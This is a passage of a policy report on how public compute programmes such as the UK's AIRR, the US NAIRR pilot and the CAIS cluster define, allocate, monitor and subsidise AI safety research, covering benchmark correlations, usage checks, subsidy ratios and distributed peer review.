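| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
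| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text doesn't give the answer | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Higher scores mean safer behaviour on every benchmark, so the lower sycophancy scores of more capable models mean that they tended to be more sycophantic. On TruthfulQA, the ranking had an 83.1% correlation with the compute used to train each model, so a developer could rank higher just by training a bigger model.

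A benchmark's topic is a poor guide to what it measures. BBQ also has questions where the text does give the answer, and the correlation is 76.8% on those because a model mainly needs to read well. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on these questions as a safety measure. They also found a split between measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a set of exam questions, while another had a 20.1% correlation on the same questions.

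These results are good evidence that a rising safety score can simply reflect progress in capabilities. A project that uses TruthfulQA isn't necessarily capability research, though, since a team might find a way to make a model more truthful without making it more capable. A low correlation with capabilities also doesn't make a benchmark good. The sample of 26 models is small, and the 33.2% correlation for Discrim-Eval has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −8% to 64%, so the true correlation may not be low.

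The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have changed how they train chatbots since then, so sycophancy in particular could look quite different today. An official who wants to rely on a benchmark should have someone repeat the calculation on current models, which mostly requires inference. The study supports the exclusion that CAIS applies to its own cluster, but it isn't an independent endorsement, because several of the researchers, including Ren and Basart, worked at CAIS.

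A department could adapt the method to projects that modify a model. Suppose that existing models score 5 points higher on a truthfulness test for each extra unit of capability. One team raises its model's truthfulness score by 10 points and its capability by 1.8 units. Another raises the truthfulness score by 6 points and leaves capability unchanged.

first team: 10 − (5 × 1.8) = 1 point more than expected

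second team: 6 − (5 × 0) = 6 points more than expected

The second team has probably done more for safety, despite its smaller headline gain. The calculation can't be used to assess a bias audit or a scanner, because neither changes the model it examines.

### Six applications

The six applications below are invented. The answers are my reading of the two definitions, and a reviewer could dispute some of them.

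| Application | First NAIRR call | CAIS cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Detector for jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules | Yes, as resistance to attack | Yes, a preferred topic |
| Reward model that scores answers for helpfulness | Probably, as alignment with values | No, it makes a more capable assistant |
| Audit of racial bias in a hiring model | Yes, as testing | Only with a good justification |
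| AI agent that finds flaws in ordinary software | Only as a second priority | Doubtful |
| Interpretability tool that also makes training 20% faster | Yes, as interpretability | Probably not as proposed |
| Extra training to reduce a medical chatbot's errors | Yes, as accuracy and reliability | No, it improves general accuracy |

The disagreement is clearest over the medical chatbot. I think CAIS's answer is better for a pool of compute reserved for safety. Better medical advice is valuable, but the team can apply as medical researchers to the machine's general pool, where reviewers can compare the project with other medical work.

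The reward model is harder to classify. Developers use a reward model to score another model's answers during training, which teaches that model to give answers that score well. If the scores reward clear, correct and useful answers, the project is ordinary product development, and the MT-Bench result suggests that success would look much like higher capability. If the scores only penalise answers that flatter the user or assist with fraud, CAIS could reasonably accept the project. A reviewer can't tell which from the project's title and should ask for the instructions the human raters will follow.

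CAIS wants work on transparency but states no exception for transparency research that also improves capabilities, so the interpretability tool is a hard case for its staff. A company that spends $1 billion on training could save about $170 million if the tool made training 20% faster, so it has good reason to pay for that part of the work itself. A government could classify the project by how the team plans to spend its hours. If nine-tenths go to studying what happens inside models, it is a safety project despite the speed-up, but if most go to measuring training speed, it belongs in the general pool.

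The bias audit would qualify more easily under the NAIRR list than at CAIS, which would ask why the audit matters for machine learning safety. A charity with its own priorities can reasonably ask that, but a government has laws against discrimination to enforce, so excluding the audit would be odd.

Neither definition works well for the agent that finds software flaws. The NAIRR aims all concern the study of AI, whereas this project uses AI to study ordinary software. CAIS might accept cyberdefence with a good justification, but improving the agent would also improve its general planning and reasoning. Neither definition covers the most important question, whether attackers will be able to use the agent too. I'd count the project as safety work if the team intended to search only the software that AI systems run on and to report each flaw privately to whoever can fix it.

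A workable rule is for a government to list the activities it wants, much as NSF did, and then ask whether a project's results would make AI safer even if models became no more capable. The jailbreak detector and the bias audit easily pass this test, the medical chatbot fails, and the other three depend on details that the applicant can supply. If reviewers are still unsure about a small project, they should usually accept it, because a mistake wastes a few thousand GPU hours, which could be worth less than the staff time spent on a long argument.

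### Plans and progress reports

To check how compute is used, an operator first needs a plan to compare with actual use. Dahan and colleagues advise NAIRR applicants to calculate the resources they need for each phase and to show how they did so. Reviewers use the calculation to judge the request, and the operator can use it to predict what the team will run. If a team says it will test ten models on four GPUs and then runs a job on 64, the operator has reason to ask why.

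The plan should also make one person responsible for how the compute is used. ACCESS, an NSF-funded programme that allocates supercomputer time, expects the lead researcher to know what collaborators are doing with the project's allocation. Sigma2, Norway's national computing provider, makes the project manager responsible for keeping to the application and reporting any changes as soon as possible (*Reporting of underusage*). Research often changes direction for good reasons, so teams need an easy way to update a plan, or they will be tempted not to report changes.

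NAIRR and CAIS ask for similar amounts of reporting. NAIRR's first call was for projects of up to six months. Teams had to submit about two paragraphs after one month and again after three, then a three-page report after the award. CAIS reviews projects around February, June and October, just after the deadlines for major conferences, and a team that doesn't send an update loses access. When a team requests an extension, CAIS also considers what the team has produced on the cluster.

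Reviews every four months would be too slow for many public awards. AIRR's Rapid Access allocations last three months, so a team could use up its hours before the first review. The one-month update is more useful for such short awards, especially if the operator releases a quarter of the hours at the start and the rest once it has read the update.

NAIRR also publishes each project's title, abstract and lead researcher, and requires teams to share their results openly. Other researchers can then notice when a project described as a safety evaluation produces a paper on making chatbots faster. The team will have already used the compute by then, but it will find its next application harder to justify.

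### What usage logs can show

The software that schedules jobs on a supercomputer normally records who ran each job, how many chips it used, and when it started and finished. Operators already use these records to manage how much computing time projects have. Under the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Pullback Policy*, for example, if a project in one of the main programmes has used less than 15% of its allocation by 1 May, the centre can take back up to 15% of the unused balance. A project that had used 10,000 of its 100,000 hours could lose up to 13,500 hours.

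Logs are much less useful for determining a job's purpose. A team that fine-tunes a small model to monitor other AI systems would leave almost the same record as one that fine-tunes the same model to sell insurance. Job names don't reliably distinguish the two, because a dishonest user can enter a false one.

The pattern of use sometimes reveals more than the total hours. Suppose an evaluation team is awarded 8,000 GPU hours to run finished models on a few chips at a time, but it runs one job on 64 chips for five days. That job uses 7,680 hours, which is within the award, but it looks more like training than testing. The team may have a legitimate reason, such as a model too big for a few chips, so the log is grounds for calling the team but not for suspending its access.

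More detailed monitoring could track how heavily the chips are used and how much data passes between them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both classifying computing workloads and verifying them as unsolved problems. Even if a classifier could perfectly distinguish training from inference, an official still wouldn't know whether a reward model rewards honesty or salesmanship.

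When a team uses cloud credits, the provider's bill shows which services it bought. When a team uses model credits, the company that owns the model may be able to see every prompt the team sends. Officials could use those prompts to settle most questions about purpose, but they shouldn't ask a company to report on researchers who are testing its products.

### Spot reviews, privacy and withdrawal

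Someone has to look at a job's code, data or results to learn what it was for. An operator could pick a few projects at random and ask each team to explain two or three jobs from the log, with the files open. A researcher who did the work can usually explain it in minutes, which is easier than inventing a convincing story about someone else's training data.

A programme might have 200 year-long projects, with each spot review taking two working days of staff time and each progress report taking 20 minutes to read.

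| Check | Staff time a year |
|---|---|
| Reading three reports from every project | About 27 days |
| Random reviews of 10% of projects, three times a year | 120 days |
| Reviewing every project, three times a year | 1,200 days |

The random reviews would take a little over half of one person's year. Each project would have a 27% chance of at least one review (1 − 0.9³), which is probably enough to deter a university group that hopes to apply again. It might not deter a startup that expects to run out of money first. The operator could therefore review all the largest awards and sample the rest.

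Every extra check reduces the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. A startup's code may be its most valuable asset, and a hospital's data may include patient records. Reuel and colleagues warn that hardware built to monitor powerful AI chips could also let someone spy on legitimate users. Operators should collect ordinary job records from everyone and open a project's files only during a review that the team agreed to in advance. The reviewer should have a duty of confidentiality to the team and no stake in a competitor.

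Privacy from AI companies also matters. Representatives of every organisation that supplies NAIRR's resources, including private firms, sit on the committee that matches projects to machines. Dahan and colleagues note that applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to stay hidden from the non-government partners. Making this request would be sensible for anyone who plans to expose a flaw in a partner's model.

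When CAIS finds someone using its cluster for work outside the approved research directions, it suspends that person's access, temporarily or permanently. A public programme needs smaller penalties too, because most departures from a plan will be in good faith. The programme could start by asking for a revised plan, pause the project if none arrives, and withdraw the remaining hours if the team has misled the programme. Teams should have a chance to reply before they lose anything, except when someone's safety is at risk. The programme can't recover hours already used, which is another reason to release large awards in stages.

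### Work on dangerous capabilities

Some safety projects have to handle dangerous material. A team that tests whether a model would help someone build a weapon needs to know what real help would look like, and its results could show an attacker which models and questions work best. Reviewers should identify such projects before granting access to compute, because ordinary rules for academic computing can make these projects riskier.

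NAIRR requires all results to be open, which is a good rule for most projects because other people can use and check the results. For a few projects, it would mean publishing things that nobody should publish. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some sensitive findings only with people who work on safeguards, although they admit that secrecy makes research harder to check and will often be the wrong choice. One compromise is to publish the method and overall scores but share the most dangerous questions and answers only with approved testers.

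Applicants to the first NAIRR call had to declare any export-controlled code, private datasets or health records, and to give the citizenship of team members who needed accounts, because some federal facilities restrict access. Most of these general precautions protect data. NSF has since told the new operations centre to set security requirements for NAIRR's users, partners and resources. It would make sense for the centre to also ask applicants whether their project could produce dangerous capabilities or instructions.

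Projects that answer yes need an isolated part of the machine, a short list of named users, and a specialist who reads the results before release. They also need an agreement about when to stop and whom to tell if a model proves more dangerous than expected. A university computing centre may not have the staff for this. In the UK, AISI already tests models for such dangers, so it could host the most sensitive projects on its own share of AIRR and leave the rest to the universities.

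## Which applicants qualify and how much a company may receive

A project that clearly counts as safety work can still get no compute if its developer has the wrong legal status or too little money. In the UK, subsidy law limits how much free compute a company may receive for a project, while universities are mostly exempt. In the US, the bigger problem for startups has been getting into NAIRR at all.

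### Why free compute is a subsidy

Under the UK's *Subsidy Control Act 2022*, financial assistance is a subsidy if it comes from public resources, gives one or more enterprises an economic advantage, favours them over other enterprises, and could affect competition, investment or trade. The assistance does not have to be cash. UKRI's *Local Innovation Partnerships Fund* (2026), which sets out rules for a regional research fund, lists services and facilities on favourable terms as possible forms of subsidy. Procurement Journey's *Subsidy Controls*, Scottish guidance for public buyers, gives the example of free use of equipment, which is very similar to free time on a supercomputer.

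If a startup gets free GPU hours on Isambard-AI to build a monitor, the award meets all four conditions for a subsidy. The government paid for the machine, UKRI chose the startup over other applicants, and a rival with a similar monitor has to rent its own chips. If the startup paid the market price for its hours, it would gain no economic advantage and there would be no subsidy.

An enterprise is anyone who offers goods or services on a market. A university that studies how language models work isn't doing that, so giving it free compute normally isn't a subsidy. A charity is an enterprise when it sells safety audits, but not when it does unpaid research.

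### The limits on a company's award

A public body can assess each subsidy against a set of legal principles, or it can skip the assessment by following a ready-made scheme. For research, that scheme is the *Research, Development and Innovation Streamlined Subsidy Scheme* (2023) from BEIS, then the business department. BIST planned to use it for the July 2026 cloud call, according to the UK government. AIRR's other routes apply the same support ratios, which are the maximum percentages of a company's project costs that free compute may cover.

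| Company size | Feasibility studies and industrial research | Experimental development |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 45% |
| Medium | 60% | 35% |
| Large, where eligible | 50% | 25% |

A feasibility study examines whether a project is likely to succeed. Industrial research seeks new knowledge for a new or better product, and experimental development uses existing knowledge to build or improve one. The scheme's *Research, Development and Innovation Streamlined Route Guidance* explains that small companies get more help because they find it harder to raise capital. Work close to the market gets less because private investors should be more willing to pay for it.

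UKRI counts a company as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of up to £15 million, and as medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and a turnover of up to £54 million. Companies under common control count as one enterprise, so a ten-person startup that belongs to a large security firm doesn't qualify for the small-company ratio.

### What a startup has to pay

Suppose a small assurance startup wants 20,000 GPU hours, the largest initial award on the Rapid Access route. At an assumed £4 an hour, the award is worth £80,000. The smallest project that could receive it costs:

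value of the award ÷ support ratio

| Type of work | Minimum project cost | Free compute | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial research | £114,286 | £80,000 | £34,286 |
| Experimental development | £177,778 | £80,000 | £97,778 |

The company must spend its share on the project rather than paying it to the government, and salaries count. If an engineer costs £80,000 a year, or £20,000 for a three-month Rapid Access project, the startup needs just under two engineers to cover its share for industrial research and almost five for experimental development. A company with investors and a payroll may already meet the industrial research requirement, but two founders who take no salary may not, because they have few costs to count.

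Other subsidies for the same project make the requirement harder to meet. If the startup also had a £60,000 government grant for its industrial research, the project would have to cost at least £200,000 and the company's own share would rise to £60,000. The scheme's guidance is confusing because it applies only the cash limits to combined subsidies, while the scheme itself, which is the legal text, also applies the ratios.

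A Rapid Access user who has spent over 90% of an award can request one top-up of 50% of the original award, subject to a new subsidy check. A top-up also increases the costs a startup has to cover itself. The startup in the example would then have £120,000 of compute and would need to find £51,429 for industrial research, £17,143 more than before. Its award would also pass £100,000, the threshold above which the government has to publish details in a subsidy database.

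### The value of a GPU hour

The £4 value for a GPU hour is an estimate, because AIRR's published access guidance doesn't give one. If the £20 million a year that Digital Watch reported for startups covered a tenth of the GPU hours Isambard-AI can supply in a year, each hour would be worth about £4.19. The estimate is weak because the tenth is an assumption. If the share were a fifth, each hour would be worth about £2.10.

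Market prices are a better guide than Isambard-AI's running costs, because under the subsidy scheme the value of a non-cash award depends on what the company would have paid on commercial terms. At a rental price of $3 an hour, or about £2.27, the £4 estimate is too high.

A lower value helps the startup. At £2 an hour, its 20,000 hours would be worth £40,000, and its share would fall to £17,143 for industrial research or £48,889 for experimental development, while it would still get the same chips. BIST should therefore publish a value and revise it when rental prices change, so that companies can work out whether they can afford an award before they apply.

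Cloud credits avoid this problem because they have a cash value, but using them can still require a lot of money. To use the full £400,000 available in the July cloud call, a small company would need to find £171,429 for industrial research or £488,889 for experimental development.

### How the limits affect safety tools

The startup might build a prototype of a new method for evaluating whether an AI agent is hiding what it is doing, and try it on recorded conversations and simulated tasks. This is probably industrial research, which can include prototypes in a laboratory or simulated setting, according to the *General guidance* from Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that funds business innovation. Free compute can cover 70% of the costs.

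The startup then turns the method into a monitoring product and pilots it on a bank's AI agents to find out what needs fixing. This work counts as experimental development, so the limit falls to 45%. The lower limit is reasonable if banks are likely to buy the monitor.

After the launch, the startup retrains the monitor every month on the latest attacks. This work probably gets no support, because experimental development excludes routine or periodic changes to existing products, even when they are improvements. The exclusion matters more for security tools than for most software, because a monitor soon stops catching new attacks if nobody updates it. Audits for paying clients don't qualify either. An evaluation company that runs an old test on a new model may also fail to qualify, since research and development has to be novel and have an uncertain outcome.

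The difference between the two ratios gives companies a reason to describe product development as research. Doing so would save the startup in the example £63,492, but it would be risky because an award made in the wrong category loses the scheme's legal protection, and a competitor could challenge the award.

Some projects include both kinds of work. The scheme's guidance allows a blended ratio, so a small company that spends 60% of its budget on industrial research and 40% on experimental development could receive up to 60% of its costs. Innovate UK instead tells applicants to enter whichever category covers most of the work. An applicant with a mixed project should ask UKRI which rule applies before setting its budget.

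The ratios make less sense for free tools. A charity might build a monitor that is ready for use but will never have a paying customer, so an official can't judge from how close the monitor is to market whether investors will fund it. AIRR's published rules still apply the ratios to non-academic organisations, including charities, that do experimental development. A small charity might have to cover 55% of the costs even if its award isn't legally a subsidy, while a university that built the same tool wouldn't have to cover any.

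### Room for more generous terms

BIST could exempt charities from the ratios when their work isn't commercial. It also has some legal room to help companies, because the streamlined scheme allows an extra 15 percentage points when a company works with a university that keeps the right to publish its own results. That would cut the startup's share of the near-market project from £97,778 to £53,333. The partners have to share the project's risks and results, so paying a university to run tests isn't enough. AIRR's published ratios don't include this bonus, but it would be useful because a university could check the startup's claims and publish what it found.

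Small awards can also be given as minimal financial assistance. The Act originally limited this to £315,000 per enterprise over three financial years, with no cap on the share of a project's costs it could cover. UKRI already expects to use this route when small companies win competitions in its regional fund. An £80,000 compute award would be well below the original limit, and the two founders without salaries could accept it. But a company that pays none of the cost has less reason to request only the hours it needs.

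BIST could also write its own subsidy scheme. For example, it could cover 70% of a small company's costs for any safety tool the company released free of charge, however close the tool was to being ready for use. Officials would have to assess the new scheme against the legal principles, but the government will have to revisit the rules anyway because the streamlined scheme ends on 4 January 2029, before AIRR's new £750 million machine is due to reach full service.

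### Who can't apply

#### Independent researchers

AIRR's Gateway route is open to companies of any size, charities, non-profits and research organisations, including universities and NHS bodies. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, the current notice for the route, mentions "individual research", but an independent researcher can't apply alone because a project's leader must be under contract to an eligible organisation for longer than the project lasts. The team also can't use Gmail addresses.

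UKRI doesn't explain the rule, but presumably wants an organisation that can confirm who the users are and answer for what they do. That is sensible, because someone could use the machine to train a harmful model. But the rule also excludes people in the position Neel Nanda was in when he wrote TransformerLens.

The obvious way for an independent researcher to qualify is through a host institution. A university could give the researcher a six-month contract to lead a three-month Gateway project, which would not have to meet a support ratio. If the researcher set up a company instead, it would need to find £17,143 to receive a full Gateway award for industrial research, with compute valued at £4 an hour. Busy departments have little reason to take on the paperwork for someone they don't know, so the government could pay a few universities to act as hosts.

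Being hosted by an organisation may not be enough to qualify for the largest awards. The UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, accepted a "substantial relationship" with an organisation in place of a contract, but academic projects needed a leader employed at lecturer level or equivalent. Most doctoral students and many postdoctoral researchers would have needed a senior colleague to lead their project.

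#### Foreign teams

The UK government says all AIRR projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. A 2025 science call also required applicants to be based in the UK throughout the project (*AIRR Compute Opportunity*, 2025). Companies must be registered in the UK, although subsidy law doesn't require this. Under the streamlined scheme, a foreign company can receive a subsidy if it does the work in the UK and plans to exploit the results in or from the country.

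British taxpayers pay for the machines, so a preference for British projects is easy to defend. The argument is weaker for safety research, because a Canadian team that finds a flaw in a popular chatbot also protects the chatbot's British users. A foreign team can look for a UK partner to lead the project and run the computing, though UKRI expects checks on international collaborations. The Alignment Project accepted applicants from anywhere, so a British programme can support foreign researchers if ministers want it to.

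#### Large companies

Large companies can apply through Gateway on less generous terms, but Rapid Access and the July cloud call were open only to small and medium-sized ones. The open access call listed no support ratio for large companies, so they may not have been able to apply to it on their own. These limits probably do little harm, since a large company can buy its own chips. They might do more harm to free tools that large companies maintain, such as Nvidia's Garak, but a university could lead a project to improve one of these tools.

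#### US startups without federal funding

The NAIRR pilot's eligibility rules have admitted startups and small businesses only if they had federal grants. One likely reason is that another agency has already vetted companies that have grants, which saves NAIRR some work. The rule disadvantages new companies, which may need compute to get the early results that would win them a grant.

Startups that qualify may not like NAIRR's rule on open results, since a company that plans to sell a secret method for detecting attacks would have to keep the method out of its project. The project should also finish within 12 months, according to *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Columbia University's guide for its researchers.

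A startup without a grant can apply for a small grant or join a university-led project. NSF has promised "practical pathways" for startups and small businesses in NAIRR's next phase. NSF could start by dropping the grant requirement for small awards and having the new operations centre check the companies. The UK already admits startups without grants, but it expects them to pay part of the project's costs.

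### The ladder of UK awards

| Route | GPU hours | Main users | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | First-time users and small tests | Open |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | Small and medium-sized companies | Open |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | Research teams and partnerships | Closed in January 2026 |
| AI for Science | 200,000 to 1 million | Researchers in priority sciences | Closed in December 2025 |
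| Sovereign AI | Up to 1 million | Selected startups | Round closed |
| Open access call | 50,000 to 1.4 million | Researchers and AI developers | Closed in July 2026 |

UKRI intended users to move up from small awards to larger ones. Under UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, the notice for the Innovator route, applicants should already have used a Gateway or Rapid Access award. If they hadn't, UKRI would treat their first month as a trial and hold back some hours until they showed the project could work at a larger scale. Applicants to the open access call were also asked for evidence of previous GPU use. These checks reduce the risk of giving a large allocation to a team whose software doesn't run on the machine.

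Safety projects fit the lowest tier of awards better than the highest. Gateway's suggested topics include making algorithms resist attacks, explain their decisions and detect bias, but the open access call gave priority to scientific research. A safety team could have applied to the call under "AI for scientific discovery", which covered new algorithms and software tools, but would have had to present its monitoring tool or test as a contribution to science.

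Companies may also be unable to receive the top award of 1.4 million hours. The streamlined subsidy scheme limits each company to £3 million per project, which is 750,000 hours at £4 each. The full award would fit within that limit only if each hour were worth £2.14 or less. This limit doesn't apply to a university doing non-commercial research.

When only Gateway and Rapid Access are open, a startup with a working prototype can top up its Rapid Access award to 30,000 hours, but then has to wait for another call. It can apply again for a different project, but subsidy law forbids splitting one project into several to avoid the limits. If the wait is six months, a company with six months of cash could run out of money. BIST could keep a route open all year for awards of about 50,000 hours. Twenty such awards would use a million hours, or about 2% of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year.

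## Choosing among applicants

A safety developer who qualifies for public compute still has to compete with other applicants. In 2026, UKRI allocated large awards on the UK's Isambard-AI by having applicants score one another's proposals, while Sovereign AI picked startups much as an investor would. The US and the EU also run quicker routes for smaller requests. None of these methods excludes safety tools, but some of the criteria favour scientists and companies that already use a lot of GPUs.

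### The open access call, step by step

The open access call had a budget of up to 8 million GPU hours, about 17% of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. UKRI had offered a quarter as much through the earlier Innovator call. The full budget would cover 160 of the smallest awards or five of the largest.

Under the rules of the *AI open access call*, UKRI staff first checked that each applicant was eligible and that the project was within the call's scope. The remaining proposals went to distributed peer review, in which applicants score one another's proposals. Each applicant received up to five proposals to score, with requests of different sizes.

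The *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026) gives reviewers three to four weeks to rate each proposal from one to five stars. They should write at least 250 words of comments, which the applicant later reads unedited. They can't use generative AI, because the proposals are confidential. Reviewers forfeit their own application if they miss the deadline or keep giving scores they can't justify.

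Reviewers judge proposals on four criteria:

- fit with the call's priority areas, and credible research outcomes
- ambition, novelty or an opportunity that wouldn't exist without AIRR
- earlier use of GPUs, and evidence that progress depends on access to more compute
- ethics and responsible research

Applicants who review each other's proposals could mark rivals down to improve their own chances. To prevent this, UKRI sorts proposals into separate pools, each with its own share of the hours, and has applicants review proposals from a different pool. A low score then frees hours only for others in the pool under review, so the reviewer gains nothing. The Innovator route already used separate pools for the same reason, according to UKRI's reviewer guidance, *AIRR access* (2025).

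UKRI then sorts the scored proposals into three tiers. The top tier gets hours first, and the middle tier gets whatever is left. If there aren't enough hours for a whole tier, UKRI draws lots among the proposals that reviewers have judged good enough, a method called partial randomisation. For example, if a pool had 1 million hours and its top tier used 700,000, UKRI would draw lots among the middle-tier proposals for the other 300,000. Officials from UKRI and BIST make the final decision. The call closed on 17 July and the first projects could start on 24 August, only 38 days later.

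None of the four criteria covers whether a project is worth the hours it requests. One project that uses 1.4 million hours takes the place of 28 projects that use 50,000 each. If officials rank projects only by star rating, they could choose one large five-star project over 28 four-star projects that would together have produced far more. Since most safety tools need little compute, their developers would benefit if UKRI set aside part of each pool's budget for small requests.

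### Do applicants make good reviewers?

Distributed peer review comes from astronomy, where too many researchers also compete for time on expensive shared machines. Merrifield and Saari proposed it in *Telescope Time Without Tears* (2009). Mason and colleagues explain in *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) that the observatory tried it for a programme with monthly deadlines because it couldn't expect a committee of volunteers to meet every month.

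The largest body of evidence comes from ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile. In *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, Carpenter and Corvillón (2026) compared about 12,000 proposals judged by panels with about 8,000 judged by applicants. Under the newer system, review by applicants, each reviewer ranks ten proposals and each proposal gets ten reviews. The two systems favoured broadly the same kinds of proposal.

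Reviewers at ALMA often disagreed under both systems. Two people ranking a pair of proposals at random would agree on the order half the time. Applicants agreed 56% to 57% of the time, and so did panel members before they met. After the panels discussed the proposals, agreement rose to between 63% and 71%. Discussion may improve decisions, but people tend to agree more after talking to one another, whether or not they are right.

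ALMA's change of system wasn't a controlled experiment, since the observatory began hiding applicants' names from reviewers at the same time. *Applicants as reviewers* describes a more direct test, in which the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, judged 140 humanities and cultural studies proposals both ways. The foundation had 323 applicants review four or five proposals each, while a panel of eight judged a shortlist drawn up by staff. The applicants chose ten proposals and the panel chose eleven, but only three were on both lists. Two random selections of those sizes would have shared fewer than one on average.

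The overlap is small, but eight of the applicants' ten choices reached the panel's final stage, according to *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which ran the study with the foundation. The two groups therefore disagreed mostly about which of the better proposals to fund. The applicants' choices were also unstable. When the researchers resampled the reviews 500 times, an average of only 5.5 of the original ten winners won again.

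Neither study measured which proposals led to better research, so neither shows which system selects better proposals. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) gathered randomised experiments from working journals, conferences and funding agencies, and found that researchers across the field had done little to test what causes better or worse decisions.

The evidence on speed is stronger. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* reports that distributed review cut about three months from a UKRI funding decision, making it 53% to 65% faster than usual. The unit belonged partly to UKRI, so it was assessing its own organisation, but the dates are easy to check.

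Having applicants review each other's proposals can speed up decisions without reducing the total work. In the Volkswagen trial, each person spent about 60% less time reviewing, but each proposal received at least three times as much attention because many more people took part. The work moves from a few panellists to every applicant. At three hours a review, five reviews would take about two working days, which is a nuisance for a university group but a real burden for a startup with two founders.

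#### How many reviews does a proposal need?

The UK Metascience Unit also measured how consistent the average score was on a scale from 0 to 1. Consistency rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. A standard formula for averaging scores fits both results fairly well if a single reviewer's consistency is 0.18:

consistency of n reviewers = 0.18n ÷ (1 + 0.18 × (n − 1))

With five reviewers, the most a typical open access proposal would get, the formula gives 0.52. That is acceptable for a 50,000-hour project but low for a request for 1.4 million hours, worth millions of pounds. Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* points out that funders find it exceptionally hard to recruit nine reviewers. Distributed review makes this easier because every applicant must review, so UKRI could ask for nine reviews of the largest requests and keep five for the rest.

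#### Unfamiliar subjects and familiar names

A safety proposal may be assigned to five physicists, but ALMA's experience is mildly reassuring. When 228 reviewers rated a sample of other reviewers' comments, they judged 54% to be high quality, 36% adequate and 10% low quality. Comments from reviewers who knew little about a proposal's subject were rated about as highly as those from specialists, and students' comments about as highly as senior researchers'. But the raters judged whether the comments were clear and useful, not whether they were correct. All the reviewers were also astronomers, whereas AIRR's applicants range from biologists to software companies.

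Reputation may be a bigger problem for startups. ALMA's most experienced applicants ranked lower once the observatory began hiding who wrote each proposal, which suggests that their names had helped them. AIRR's reviewers can open the application form, which includes details of the organisation and the team. UKRI could put those details in a separate file for staff, so that an unknown company competes with a famous laboratory on the quality of its plan.

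### Drawing lots

The case for a lottery rests on how much reviewers disagree. If almost half the winners would change with a different sample of reviews, chance already decides many awards. Drawing lots among proposals of similar quality makes the role of chance explicit and saves officials from inventing reasons to choose between them.

It is much less clear that lotteries lead to better research. After running simulations and trials, the UK Metascience Unit concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to call partial randomisation a highly effective funding tool. Its trials covered lotteries among fundable proposals near the budget cut-off, whereas UKRI can draw lots for AIRR across the whole middle tier, and in the top tier if there aren't enough hours.

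Holding a lottery within a wide middle tier discards useful information, because five reviewers' average score is still some indication of quality even though reviewers are inconsistent. A narrow tier near the cut-off discards less. Lotteries also work badly for very large requests. In a pool of 2 million hours, one project could win 1.4 million and leave little for anyone else. UKRI could draw lots for requests of up to, say, 200,000 hours and have officials decide the larger ones and publish their reasons.

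A lottery among middle-tier applications might help an unusual safety project that divides its reviewers, because the project would have the same chance as a conventional one that everyone mildly likes. But the lottery can't help a project that misses the middle tier because reviewers marked it down for not fitting the criteria.

### Sovereign AI: choosing like an investor

Sovereign AI names safety among its interests. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists six focus areas for compute: compute efficiency, next-generation models, health and life sciences, scientific discovery, trust and assurance, and dual-use systems (those with both civilian and military uses). It judges startups on four criteria:

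- strategic relevance to the UK
- a path to growth
- technical quality and research ambition
- a material need for compute

The products that Sovereign AI's *Request for Founders* seeks from trust and assurance companies include tools for evaluating AI systems and attacking them to find weaknesses, systems for monitoring and auditing AI agents, and products based on interpretability research. This list covers nearly every kind of safety tool and is far more welcoming than anything in the open access call.

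The fund's choices look rather different. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* describes the six companies that the fund named in April 2026 to receive compute. At least two more have followed. Tech.eu's *The UK government's £500M VC fund invests in UK security startup Augur* (2026) reported on Augur in October, and the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026) announced Potential Sciences in November.

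| Company | Main work | Connection with safety tools |
|---|---|---|
| Prima Mente | AI models of biology, for research on brain disease | None apparent |
| Twig Bio | AI for designing microbes used in manufacturing | None apparent |
| Odyssey | Models that learn how the physical world behaves | None apparent |
| Cursive | AI agents that improve as people use them | None apparent |
| Cosine | Coding agents for defence and regulated industries | Customers can run the agents on their own secure machines |
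| Doubleword | Software for running AI models cheaply | Includes tools for governing and auditing models |
| Augur | Security | Unclear |
| Potential Sciences | AI for designing chemicals and medicines | None apparent |

None of the eight companies clearly focuses on building safety tools. Doubleword comes closest, with software that lets a bank or a government department audit a model inside its own systems, but its main business is making inference cheaper. Augur may protect buildings or networks rather than AI, and Cursive does capability research. Cosine received an award of 500,000 GPU hours to train a coding model, according to BeBeez.

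The fund's share purchases follow a similar pattern. Sovereign AI's *Portfolio Careers* lists Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. In November the fund also invested in the chip designer Fractile (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026)) and the defence company Agon (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026)).

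This doesn't prove that the fund is biased against safety. It had received more than 200 applications by June, so eight recipients would mean a success rate of about 4%. If ten safety startups had applied, each with a 4% chance, there would be a 66% chance that none won. The fund could settle the matter by publishing the number of applications and awards in each focus area.

#### Shares and the right to invest later

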